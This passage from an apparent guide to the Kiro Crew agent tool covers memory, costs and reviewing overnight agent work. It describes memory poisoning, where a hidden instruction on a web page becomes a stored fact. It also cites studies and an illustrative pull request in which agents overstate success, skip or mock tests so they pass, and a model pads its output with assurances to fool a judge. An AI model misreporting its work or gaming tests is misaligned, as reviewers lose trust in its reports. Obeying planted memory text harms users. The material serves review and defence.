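| Project context, such as current branches | The same process | At the start of a session | Settings → Memory, or `projects.md` |
| History, in daily summaries | A background process, once a session has been idle for three hours | At the start of a session, in less detail as it ages | Settings → Memory, or the `history` folder |
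| Facts, such as the name of a server | The user or a model | At the start of a session | Settings → Memory |
| Past events, in short notes | A background process, after three idle hours | With a message that matches them | Settings → Memory |
| Lessons | A correction or a command | At the start of a session | The dashboard, or `kirocrew learn list` and `remove` |
| Skills | Kiro Crew, the user or an import | As a list, from which the agent opens what it needs | Agent Capabilities → Skills |
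| Documents | The user | When the agent searches them | Customize → Knowledge |

Kiro Crew overwrites the preferences and project files at each update, so a line the user adds by hand may disappear 30 messages later. A rule that needs to last should be saved as a lesson.

The agent receives full history entries for the first two weeks. From day 14 it gets only the first entry of each day and a count of the rest, and from day 61 only the date and the count. Kiro Crew stops loading a day's history after six months and deletes it after a year. All Things Distributed's *The oldest architecture in computing* (2026) defends this kind of forgetting, arguing that an agent that kept everything would eventually spend more time sorting old context than working. Even so, the limits Kiro documented in August allow up to 86,500 characters of memory at the start of a session, and the model has to process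 all of it.

Kiro CLI and the Kiro editor have a separate feature that is also called Memory. Users can delete those memories with the `/memories` command in Kiro CLI, but they probably won't find Kiro Crew's lessons there.

### From "use pnpm, not npm" to a later session

npm and pnpm are two programs that install JavaScript packages. Kiro uses "use pnpm, not npm" on its product page as an example of a correction that a developer should have to make only once. Suppose an agent has just run `npm install` in a project that uses pnpm, and the developer types those words.

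1. If the agent recognises the correction, it calls a tool named `learn_add`, which saves a lesson immediately. Since version 0.11.0, the chat shows a row when this happens, with a link to review the lessons.
2. If the agent doesn't call the tool, a background process can still find the correction when it reads the conversation, after the session has been idle for three hours.
3. Either way, Kiro Crew compares the new lesson with the existing ones. If more than half the keywords overlap, the new lesson replaces the old one.
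4. The next new session starts with a block headed "Learned corrections", which contains the lesson and the instruction "ALWAYS follow these. They override default behavior."
5. When the developer asks for another package, the agent should run `pnpm add`.

The second step can make memory look broken. A developer who corrects the agent and opens a new chat an hour later may see the same mistake, because the background process hasn't run yet. Saying "remember to use pnpm" is more reliable, since it asks the agent to save the lesson immediately.

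It is unclear whether the lesson applies to one project or to all of them. In the README, Kiro describes a correction made in chat as a "workspace-scoped lesson", which applies only to that project. But the notes for the first public version promise that a lesson "sticks in every future session", as Kiro put it. Lessons added from a terminal are global by default, according to Kiro's *CLI reference* of 20 October. A developer who cares about the difference can choose the scope explicitly:

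```bash
kirocrew learn list
kirocrew learn remove "use pnpm"
kirocrew learn add "use pnpm, not npm" --scope workspace
```

Kiro Crew adds lessons when a session starts, so a chat already open in another tab may continue without a new lesson. The same could happen to a scheduled job that reuses its session.

A lesson is also only an instruction, and the model can ignore it. The repository is often a better place for a rule that belongs to the project. Slides on repository memory from UT Austin distinguish personal preferences, which can stay private, from project facts, which "must travel with the checkout" so that other agents and new copies of the code have them too. The slides recommend a test or configuration setting when the repository can detect the mistake automatically. The choice of package manager is a good candidate, because a check can reject any change that adds npm's lock file.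 Otherwise, the team can put the rule in a steering file, a Markdown file in the `.kiro/steering` folder that Kiro Crew loads automatically.

Kiro also advertises that Kiro Crew saves lessons from failed tasks, but its August guide to memory explains only how corrections become lessons. After a failed run, the developer should check the list of lessons to see whether Kiro Crew saved any and whether they are correct.

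### Skills and documents

A lesson is usually one sentence, while a skill can describe a whole procedure, such as how to release a new version. At launch, Kiro said Kiro Crew turns repeated patterns into skills. Kiro's *Skills* covers writing skills by hand and importing them from GitHub, but not how many repetitions it takes before Kiro Crew creates one automatically or whether the user approves it first.

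Each skill is a Markdown file in `~/.kiro/crew/skills/`. By default, the agent receives only an index with each skill's name, description and location, and it reads the full file when the skill seems relevant. If the description is vague, the agent may never use a good skill. The user can mark a skill as always on, which puts its full text in every eligible session. An imported skill stays at the version the user installed until they import it again, even if its author updates it.

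The knowledge library holds material that the user chooses, such as API references and instructions for handling incidents. According to Kiro's *Knowledge*, the agent searches it when a request calls for stored documentation or matches one of the sources, and each result includes its source. Kiro Crew checks an approved folder for new files about every five minutes. It fetches a web page once and doesn't update it until somebody presses Sync, so an agent can quote an API reference that its publisher has since corrected.

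Kiro Crew can fetch a page for the library only after the user has allowed that exact hostname. A setting that lets agents add documents they read while working is off by default. Deleting a source removes everything Kiro Crew derived from it but leaves the original file on disk.

### Search by meaning and by keyword

Kiro Crew searches memory by meaning using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search for "login failure" can find a note about an "authentication error". Until the model has downloaded, Kiro Crew searches by keyword alone and may miss that note because the two phrases share no words.

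For stored facts, Kiro Crew combines both methods:

score = 0.6 × similarity in meaning + 0.4 × keyword match

If the similarity is 0.7 and no keywords match, the combined score is 0.42, while a keyword search alone gives zero. The pnpm lesson doesn't depend on these scores, because Kiro Crew adds lessons to the prompt without requiring a matching search.

Notes on past events also lose rank with age:

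score = similarity × (0.7 + 0.3 × importance) × e^(−0.03 × days)

A note with a similarity of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5 scores 0.68 on the day Kiro Crew writes it and 0.34 after 23 days. At that point, a new note with the same importance and a similarity of only 0.5 ranks higher, at 0.43. The agent receives at most eight notes with each message, so recent but loosely related notes can displace an old one that describes exactly the same problem. The full report on a serious incident is safer in the knowledge library.

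The formula halves every memory's score every 23 days, regardless of importance, although Kiro writes that important memories "decay slower". Importance multiplies the score by an amount that stays the same as the memory ages, so the most important memory ranks level with an equally relevant but unimportant one that is about 12 days newer.

### How a memory goes wrong

One of Kiro's examples of a correction is "No, don't cache that — the value changes per request." If the background process shortens this to "don't cache values", an agent may later refuse to cache a list of countries that never changes. A developer can spot such a lesson when an agent avoids a sensible method everywhere and gives an odd reason, and can replace it with one that says when it applies.

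Conflicting lessons are harder to notice because the agent may follow a different one each time. In *Why your AI coding assistant plateaus after week one*, the developer henrylyadamo describes notes that recommended a pattern on line 200 and banned it on line 1,800, with nothing to show which was current. When two facts conflict, Kiro Crew keeps the one with the higher confidence score, or the newer one if the scores are equal. For lessons, it compares keywords, so conflicting lessons such as "use pnpm" and "run `npm ci` before a release" could both survive. It can also remove a lesson that is still right. For example, "Use npm, not pnpm, in the old shop" might replace the rule for the new shop because the two share most of their words.

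A lesson can also become outdated when the code changes. None of Kiro's three documented kinds of fading applies to lessons. If the team switches from pnpm to another program, every new session will still begin with an instruction to use pnpm, and the agent may undo part of the switch. GitHub's Copilot agents guard against this by checking a memory before using it. In GitHub's (2026) example, one agent learns a project's log file format during a code review, and a second agent verifies that memory before applying it to a new service. Kiro's documentation describes no comparable check of lessons against the current code, so the developer should review the list after any large change.

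The most serious case is text from a stranger that becomes a stored fact. A web page might claim that the project's packages now come from a different server. If the background process saves that claim, a hidden instruction that would have ended with one session can affect later ones, as a fact that nobody on the team remembers supplying. Kiro Crew rejects model-supplied facts whose confidence is below 0.8, and when it observes a Slack channel, it records only messages from approved people. But a model could still be confident about a false statement on a page that the owner asked it to read, and neither rule would block it.

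The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* recommends keeping approved instructions apart from durable information and temporary notes, so that people can see what an agent carries forward. Kiro Crew does this only in part. It separates lessons from history, but it appears to give lessons extracted by the background process the same authority as those the user typed.

### Finding and removing a bad memory

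The Audit tab in the memory settings lists each time Kiro Crew created or updated a memory, with the time and details. It also lists "conflict skip" and "conflict retire" events, which presumably mean that Kiro Crew kept an existing memory instead of a new one or replaced it with the new one. The tab can help a developer trace a false memory once someone suspects it. If a strange fact appeared at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, for example, the developer can look for a session that was running then or one that had gone quiet three hours earlier.

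Two session modes prevent new memories from being saved: Incognito, which still uses stored memory, and Temporary, which doesn't. Temporary is the better choice for reading an unfamiliar website or a stranger's ticket, because the chat then contains no private details from memory that a hidden instruction could expose. The agent can still use its tools to change files in either mode.

A snapshot is a backup of memory, skills, schedules and settings in one file, which `kirocrew snapshot` creates. According to Kiro's *Snapshot & restore*, dated 11 September, Kiro Crew doesn't make local snapshots automatically, so the developer has to schedule them. Restoring one can also leave the problem in place. If a memory database already exists, Kiro Crew merges the snapshot into it without overwriting anything, and the bad memory stays. To go back to the earlier state, the developer has to ask for a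 replacement:

```bash
kirocrew stop
kirocrew restore ~/.kiro/crew/snapshots/kirocrew-snapshot-2026-08-15.tar.gz \
  --components memory --mode replace
kirocrew restart
```

Adding `--dry-run` to the restore command previews the result. Replacing current memories with a snapshot removes the good ones added since then along with the bad, although Kiro Crew saves the old state in a folder whose name begins with `pre-restore`. For one bad lesson, `kirocrew learn remove` is simpler. If a memory is deleted because it contains something private, older snapshots may still hold it, and merging one could bring it back.

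### Testing whether memory helps

AWS doesn't appear to have published any measurement of whether Kiro Crew's memory or skills improve its agents' work. The program's `kirocrew eval` command runs test scenarios across several sessions, but Kiro's documentation includes no scores from it.

A team can run its own comparison by giving each of ten typical tasks to an Incognito chat and a Temporary chat, starting from the same commit, then counting the tests that pass and the corrections a person has to make. Incognito is better than an ordinary session here because the agent can't use what it learns on one task to help with the next. Steering files should load in both modes, so a difference would come from memory and not from the project's written rules. Each task needs several runs because the same agent's results can vary a lot between runs.

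## What a run costs

Kiro Crew is free to use, but every call its agents make to a language model costs money. Calls from Kiro's own agents count against the developer's Kiro subscription, which also covers the Kiro editor, Kiro CLI and Kiro Web. An overnight run that goes wrong can therefore use up credits the developer needed for the rest of the month.

### Plans and credits

Kiro charges for model use in credits. Kiro's *Pricing* listed these plans in October 2026, before tax:

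| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | Monthly use at which the next plan costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 50 | Not applicable, because free users can't buy extra credits |
| Pro | $20 | 1,000 | 1,500 credits |
| Pro+ | $40 | 2,000 | 3,500 credits |
| Pro Max | $100 | 5,000 | 7,500 credits |
| Power | $200 | 10,000 | No larger plan |

Credits cost 2 cents each within a paid plan and 4 cents as extras. A Pro user who needs 1,500 credits pays $40 whether they buy 500 extra or move up to Pro+. Extra credits come in packs from $5 to $100 and last 12 months, while a plan's unused credits expire at the end of the month. Packs are better for one busy month, and larger plans for jobs that run every day. Free users who run out must wait until the next month, according to Kiro's *Usage beyond plan limits*.

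The pricing page gives no rate for converting tokens into credits. According to Kiro's *Related questions*, customers pay "by request, not by token", but a request that uses many tokens counts as more than one credit. Long conversations therefore cost more, though customers can't calculate the exact price in advance.

The cost of a run depends heavily on the model. By default, Kiro uses Auto, which chooses a model for each task. Kiro estimates that a task costing 10 credits with Auto would cost 20 with Claude Opus 5.5, 0.6 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.5 with Qwen3 Coder Next. GPT-6.2 Astra, which Kiro offers to organisations as a preview, costs 7.2 times as much as Auto. Some models also cost more when the prompt is long. Haiku's rate rises fivefold above 100,000 tokens, and the GPT-5.6 models double in price above 272,000.

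These rates can change after a developer has set up a job. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.4 times as much as Auto at launch, according to Kiro's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna now available*, but 4.4 times as much in Kiro's November list. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna started at 0.6 times the price of Auto and later fell to 0.1, according to *Kiro's GPT-5.6 Luna credit multiplier is about 83% off* by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, but it was back at 0.6 in the November list.

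### Paying for another agent backend

When Kiro Crew runs Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic or OpenAI normally bills the customer for that use. The same is true of Warp, another tool that can run both agents. Claude Code customers either pay per token or have a subscription that includes a certain amount of use.

Anthropic reports that companies using Claude Code spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and that 90% of users stay below $30. These figures cover all kinds of use, so they're a poor guide to what an overnight agent run might cost.

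### Where the tokens go

Much of the cost of an unattended run comes from repeatedly sending the same background to a model. The table uses the limits and defaults described in earlier sections.

| Feature | What it repeats | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Long task | The spec, working notes and memory, in a new session for each attempt at a step, plus a session for each review | For twelve steps, 24 sessions if all goes well, or 72 if the reviewer rejects the first two attempts at every step |
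| Subagents | The user's preferences, lessons and project context, in each subagent's session | Once per subagent, and again at each of its model calls |
| Scheduled job | By default, the conversation from all its earlier runs | At every run |
| Heartbeat | The check itself | 1,440 times a day for each thing it watches |

A single subagent can become expensive. It is allowed 1,000 tool calls, each followed by a model call. If it makes all of them and its conversation averages 50,000 tokens, it processes 50 million tokens.

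InfoQ reports, without giving figures, that some early users said Kiro Crew can use tokens "significantly faster" than Kiro CLI. This is plausible even for an ordinary chat, because Kiro Crew adds memory and lessons to the prompt. Its default agent also comes with two built-in MCP servers, according to Kiro's *Agents*, and the model has to process their tool descriptions. The background processes that update memory probably call a model too.

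Memory may also save some tokens, because agents have less to look up when project details are already stored. Mathi M, a solution architect at Verizon quoted by InfoQ, expected memory to save "tons of redundant prompt engineering", though that would mainly save the developer's time.

A developer can measure the difference in credit use by giving the same small task to Kiro CLI and Kiro Crew, starting from the same commit and using the same model. Repeating the test with several tasks gives a fairer comparison. Since version 3.1.0, Kiro CLI's `/usage` command has shown the credits used in a session, and Kiro Crew shows credits below each reply.

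One user's figures for another product, GitHub Copilot, give an idea of the scale. *Github's new AI Credit Usage Report*, a post on the programming site DEV, describes a three-hour agent session that took in 35.9 million tokens. At about $3 per million, that would have cost $108, but the user's plan covered all except about $10. The user estimated that starting a new session after every two or three tasks would have cut the total by 60% to 70%, which is plausible, but hadn't tested this.

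### Whether a heartbeat calls a model

Each heartbeat check probably calls a model, though Kiro's documentation doesn't specify this. A heartbeat is an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Monitor pipeline for failures", so something has to work out which command to run and what the result means. In OpenClaw, which inspired Kiro Crew, heartbeats are "periodic agent turns", according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. Kiro's documentation lists only scripts and commands as work that runs "without a model call".

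To find out, a developer can set a heartbeat to watch something that won't change, leave everything else idle for an hour and compare the credit balance before and after. Kiro charges at least 0.01 credits for a task, so 60 checks that each call a model should use at least 0.6 credits. Kiro updates the balance at least every five minutes.

### Illustrative example: watching a pipeline

Suppose a team wants to know when its deployment pipeline fails. A check every five minutes runs 288 times a day, and a check every minute runs 1,440 times. Each check needs two model calls, one in which the model asks for the pipeline's status and one in which it reads the answer. The example assumes these token counts:

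- The instructions, tool descriptions and job prompt take 5,000 tokens in each call.
- Memory and other background take 12,000 tokens in each call. This is within the range of 10,000 to 15,000 or more that OpenClaw Optimization's *Light Context Mode*, part of an unofficial guide, gives for OpenClaw. Kiro Crew's actual figure could be quite different.
- The pipeline's status takes 1,000 tokens and appears only in the call that reads it.

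With full context, a check uses 2 × (5,000 + 12,000) + 1,000 = 35,000 tokens. Kiro Crew has a "Minimal context" option for scheduled jobs, which leaves out all background except the job's instructions and any required project guidance. If that removes all 12,000 tokens, a check uses 11,000.

| | Tokens per check | Per day, every five minutes | Per day, every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 35,000 | 10.1 million | 50.4 million |
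| Minimal context | 11,000 | 3.2 million | 15.8 million |
| Script with no model call | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $3 per million tokens, the five-minute check with full context would cost about $30 a day, and the one-minute check about $151. Discounts for recently processed text could make the real bill much lower. Even so, 90% of Claude Code's business users spend less than $30 a day on all their work.

With a Kiro subscription, the minimum charge alone would come to 86 credits a month for the five-minute check and 432 for the one-minute check. The five-minute check would use up the Pro allowance at about 0.12 credits per run, and the one-minute check would do so at 0.023.

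All of these figures assume that each check starts a new session. By default, the job reuses one session. If it does, and each check adds 1,500 tokens to the conversation, the five-minute job with full context processes about 134 million tokens on its first day, 13 times as many as in the table. This assumes a model with a context window of a million tokens. With a smaller window, Kiro Crew would start summarising the conversation much sooner. On Haiku 5.5, the conversation would pass 100,000 tokens in less than five hours, and the higher rate would apply from then on.

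### Cutting the cost

A script is the best choice for the pipeline, since "failed" is a plain fact that a program can check. This command runs one every five minutes:

```bash
kirocrew cron add "pipeline-check" "" --every 300 \
  --script ~/.kiro/crew/crons/pipeline.py:run \
  --no-persistent-session --minimal-context
```

If the pipeline has failed, the script can send a message to Kiro Crew's webhook, which starts an agent to look for the cause. The team then pays for model use only when there is a failure to investigate. The script should record which failures it has already reported, or it will start another agent every five minutes until somebody fixes the pipeline.

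Jobs that need judgement but no history, such as deciding whether a new bug report sounds urgent, can use minimal context and a new session for each run. In the example, minimal context saves 69% of the tokens. The agent may do worse without its memory, so it's worth comparing a few results before leaving the setting on. Kiro documents the option for scheduled jobs but not for heartbeats, which is a reason to replace a long-running heartbeat with a scheduled job. The `cron-cost-optimize` skill reads the run history of existing jobs and recommends a script, minimal context or full context for each, but it doesn't change the jobs.

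A cheaper model can save even more credits. Moving a task from Auto to Haiku 5.5 cuts its price by 94% if both use the same number of tokens. The user can create an agent with the cheaper model and select that agent for the job with `--agent`. The default agent's model setting is also called `auto`, but according to Kiro's guide to agents, it uses whichever model the user has configured in Kiro CLI. A developer who chooses Opus there for a hard problem may raise the price of every scheduled job without noticing. For difficult work, a cheaper model can end up costing more, as Lyu and colleagues found with cheaper subagents.

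Using fewer agents usually helps too, except on separate checks like those of the twelve packages in the earlier example.

Time limits save the least on an ordinary run, but they stop a stuck one from using credits all night. A job that normally takes two minutes doesn't need the default 30-minute limit. A lower cap on subagents' tool calls and an automatic pause after repeated failures help in the same way.

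### Reading the credit figure

The dashboard shows the time, credits and model below the result of each scheduled run. The monthly cost depends on how often the job runs. At 0.40 credits per run, a summary every weekday morning uses about 9 credits a month, worth 18 cents within a plan. A check every five minutes at the same rate uses 3,456 credits a month, worth $69.

If the figure rises steadily from one run to the next, the session is probably getting longer. If it jumps, the developer should check the model's name, because Kiro can switch to a fallback model when a model refuses a request. The conversation then stays on the fallback model.

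The figure may not include work by subagents or by the Task Runner's separate sessions. For a large run, comparing the account's balance before and after, with nothing else running, is safer. Kiro Crew used to estimate tokens as well, but since version 0.11.0 its Usage tab has shown only the credits the provider reports, so people who pay for Claude Code by the token should check their use with Anthropic.

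### Budget limits

For individual subscribers, Kiro's agents stop when the plan's credits and any packs run out. Organisations can let their staff continue past the plan at 4 cents per extra credit, billed at the end of the month, but this option is off by default.

At first, organisations that allowed extra use could not cap it and learned the total from the next invoice, according to Ramakrishnan in *Set a cap on overage spend, or pre-pay for it*. They can now set a cap for the whole account in the AWS console, and those that pool their credits can also limit each user. Amazon had reason to want such controls after the trouble with its internal token leaderboard.

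Kiro Crew's documented settings let a user stop a scheduled job after 10 minutes or three failures, but they include no credit limit. A job that succeeds every time can therefore use up the month's allowance without triggering either limit. The best protection is to multiply the credits used in the first run by the number of runs in a month before leaving the job on.

Work may resume after credits run out. In version 0.13.0, if an error message includes the time a usage limit resets, Kiro offers to continue the chat automatically at that time. This is useful for a migration that was going well, but a chat stuck in a loop would start using the new allowance as soon as the limit reset.

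## Checking the finished work

Somebody also has to spend time in the morning checking the work from an overnight run. Kiro's launch announcement includes a screenshot of a merged pull request with 15 changed files and every automated check passed. A reviewer would still have to find out whether the agent built what the developer asked for, and whether it weakened the tests to make them pass.

### A review in six steps

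1. Read the spec again and list what has to be true of the finished code. The agent's summary can wait, because it steers the reviewer towards what the agent thinks it did.
2. Compare the diff with the list. For each item, find the lines that implement it and a test that would fail without them. Then look for changes that no item explains. The Task Runner makes a separate commit for each step, so the reviewer can read a long diff one step at a time.
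3. Look at every change to an existing test, such as a deleted check, a skipped test or a looser limit. The settings that decide which tests run matter too.
4. Run the tests on a clean copy of the final commit. Then put the old tests back and run those against the new code.
5. Read the record of the run for failed steps, skipped steps and blocked commands.
6. Merge the work, return it or discard it.

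For a JavaScript project, steps 2 to 4 might look like this:

```bash
git fetch origin
git worktree add --detach ../review origin/reset-links
cd ../review
git diff --stat origin/main...HEAD
git diff origin/main...HEAD -- tests jest.config.js
pnpm install --frozen-lockfile
pnpm test
git restore --source="$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)" \
  -- tests jest.config.js
pnpm test
```

The new worktree leaves out any uncommitted local settings the agent created. Running the tests also runs the agent's code, so the reviewer should run them on a machine or in a container without production passwords.

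For step 5, the Task Runner keeps each run's status, errors and number of new plans in `~/.kiro/crew/tasks/runs.json`. If that number isn't zero, the agent has departed from the plan the developer saw at the start. `kirocrew security audit` shows the audit trail, which can have a gap when Claude Code is the backend. According to Kiro, if Claude's own settings already approve a tool, Kiro Crew doesn't apply its deny rules to the call or log it.

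### A sample pull request with 15 files

Suppose the spec requires safer password-reset links in an online shop. A link must stop working after 30 minutes or after one use, and the email must mention the time limit. Everything else must work as before. The project has 412 tests. In the morning, the agent reports that links now expire and work only once, and that all tests pass. Its pull request has the kinds of faults that reviewers should expect.

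| Files | Number | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Reset page and email | 4 | The code rejects used links, but nothing ever records that somebody has used one |
| Shared token code and database migration | 2 | The 30-minute limit also applies to the tokens that keep customers logged in |
| New tests | 2 | Nine tests, one of which replaces the database with a mock, a stand-in that always answers "this link has been used" |
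| Existing tests | 2 | One has the new email text, as expected, and the other now skips a login test |
| Documentation | 2 | Both files describe single-use links, which don't work yet |
| Package list, lock file and test settings | 3 | The agent added a date library that the spec doesn't mention and gave slow tests more time |

On the clean copy, 420 tests pass, one is skipped and none fail, so the agent's claim that all tests pass is nearly true. But with the old tests restored, 410 pass and two fail. One failure is harmless because that test expects the old email. The other is more important because it is the login test, which checks that a customer is still logged in the next day.

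The run's record shows why the login test was skipped. One step failed on it twice and passed on the third attempt. The audit trail also lists a blocked `DROP TABLE` command. Kiro Crew's deny rules check commands, so they probably wouldn't stop an agent from writing the same statement into a migration file, where it would run when somebody deployed the change. The reviewer therefore opens the migration and finds that it only adds a column.

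This pull request should go back to the agent, because the general approach is sound and the reviewer can name the fixes. The agent needs to record when a link is used, apply the limit only to reset links, restore the login test and remove the extra library. Resuming the Task Runner wouldn't help, since it keeps every step that has passed. Instead, Kiro Crew can watch the pull request and wake the agent's session when a reviewer requests a change or asks a question in a comment, according to Kiro's workflow guide.

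Discarding the work is better than fixing it when the approach is wrong or the reviewer can't explain how the change works. An agent can write another version overnight, so there is little reason to spend a day fixing a bad one. The developer should correct the spec first, or the next version may have the same problems.

### Why the agent's summary is weak evidence

Coding agents often claim more than they have done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the session records. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. A claim didn't count as unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't run a test.

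They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. That share may not hold for all false claims, because users challenge only what they notice. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database error by adding commands to create the missing tables. Its code discarded every command because each began with a comment. The agent found this out only after the user restarted the server, saw the same error and complained.

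Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. When agents run overnight, nobody is there to point out the problem, and later steps may build on the false claim.

An agent's report of failure seems to be more reliable than its report of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine described the work as complete. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its program worked on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Testing the final commit guards against this mismatch.

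Agents less often invent results outright. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of 14 combinations of agent and model on small tasks, with 18 runs each. The tests counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, didn't mention a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing about it. Gemini CLI did one of these in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did. An agent has less to misreport in a small task than in a ten-hour migration, so a long run could be worse.

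### How agents change tests

In merged code, agents seem to delete tests less often than people do, although reviewers may worry most about an agent deleting a failing test. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) analysed 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Of those pull requests, 18,375 showed signs of agent involvement. They compared pull requests within the same project and controlled for size. When an agent was involved, the odds that a pull request added tests were 50% to 58% higher, the odds that it modified existing tests were 24% to 30% lower, and the odds that it deleted any were 23% to 49% lower.

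These figures cover only accepted pull requests. Reviewers may have rejected others because an agent had tampered with the tests, so the figures are a poor guide to what an unreviewed branch contains.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) covers more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects. Unlike the previous study, it found that agents were more likely than other contributors to modify tests. They were also more likely to add mocks. Both results on modified tests can be right, because the studies cover different languages and this one counts commits instead of pull requests. Mocks are often useful, but a test with too many of them may only check the answers its author supplied, like the test for used links in the sample.

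A test that passes for the wrong reason is harder to catch than a missing one. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026) of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, all of which can run under Kiro Crew. The agents could repair failing tests, but they did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour, because coding agents mostly react to failures.

New tests may also miss the new code. Dipongkor and colleagues (2026), whose work Milanese and colleagues also summarise, found that agents' tests increased coverage of the new code (the share of its lines that tests run) in only 36% of Java pull requests and 23% of Python ones. Existing tests already ran 62% of the new Java lines, leaving less to add, but only 27% of the new Python lines. A reviewer can check an important test by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether the test fails.

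### What a second agent adds and misses

A second agent can catch many false claims if it has the full record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log of what the agent did before writing it. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80% with only a short, inexpensive prompt that anyone can try: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

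The detector checks only whether a report is true, so an agent that reports honestly on a badly designed feature would pass. The detector also needs the log, and Kiro Crew soon deletes subagents' transcripts, so their claims have to be checked before morning.

The Task Runner's built-in reviewer works from the diff, so it may not know whether a command ever ran.

Confident wording can also mislead a model acting as a judge. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from the judge rose, but its accuracy didn't. It is safer to give the second agent the spec, the diff and the test output, and to withhold the first agent's summary until the second has reached its own verdict.

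### Twice as many pull requests, with fewer human comments

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when a company produces much more code. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, with no limit on tokens.

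| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Output roughly doubled, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with their colleagues' output in the same months. On this stricter comparison, AI raised output by about 46%. Typical pull requests also got larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

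The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise, but there were more pull requests overall, so each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts. The researchers read the steady share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It can't rule out slower damage, because a team may leave a fault in place, fix it without a revert or not find it for a year.

The number of reviewers grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI review more of the code and approving more of it without comment. A team that adopts Kiro Crew can expect the same pressure. The study suggests that a team can merge twice as much without an obvious rise in reverts, at least for ten months. It also shows that people may stop reading much of the code unless somebody decides which changes they must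 read. Changes to payments, logins and stored data are good candidates for required review.

As output grew, spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The work of people who run many agents may get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often someone other than the author reviewed pull requests in open-source AI projects. The rate was about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI and below 30% for contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators". The fleet operators' rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

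### More code than releases

Extra code doesn't automatically become extra software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone, the combined increases were:

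- 180% in commits
- 50% in the number of projects they worked on
- 30% in releases, the packaged versions that people can install

The researchers also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months didn't. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them.

Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code, and these steps haven't sped up as much. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort as an elasticity of 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. If code and human effort count equally and both start at 1, the output of the next stage is:

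output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code without any more human effort raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. These figures assume, for illustration, that code and human effort have equal weights, but they show why starting more agents soon stops helping when nobody has time to check the results.

The study is observational, so the people who adopted AI may have differed from those who didn't in ways the matching missed. It also leaves out software that companies build only for their own use, which many Kiro Crew users would be writing. Better review tools could also ease the limit. For now, a developer with unread pull requests gains more from reviewing them than from starting another agent.

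### The maker's own testimony

Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro at AWS, said in an interview for *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that one engineer on the team may have as many as 50 agents running at once. This claim comes from the product's maker, and Kam was describing work with Kiro in general, so the agents may not all run under Kiro Crew.

The figure is a maximum and doesn't measure how much work the agents finish. If each agent opened one pull request a day and the engineer spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 12.5 hours a day. The number is easier to believe because some of the team's agents plan, review or fix other agents' work. Even so, probably nobody reads all of the code closely.

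Kam says that without planning, an agent produces something that suits its own task but is "not great for everyone else". Engineers therefore spend more time dividing the work and writing down the team's conventions. They also sort decisions by how hard each is to undo. Kiro Crew's Apps are easy to change, so the team wants as many as possible. The team thinks more carefully about how Kiro handles memory, because people come to rely on it. A reviewer can use the same test to decide where to spend time. In the sample, the database migration deserves a closer look than the email.

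The article also recommends tracking how often a team rolls back a change or has to prompt an agent again, since staff can inflate counts of code and pull requests. Amazon had already seen staff inflate their token counts on its leaderboard.

Another Kiro team lets an agent investigate incidents but leaves the decision to a person. Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. The agent posted a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step in less than 14 minutes, so the engineer on call only had to choose what to do. The agent ran on Kiro CLI, not Kiro Crew, and one success doesn't show how often its diagnoses are wrong.

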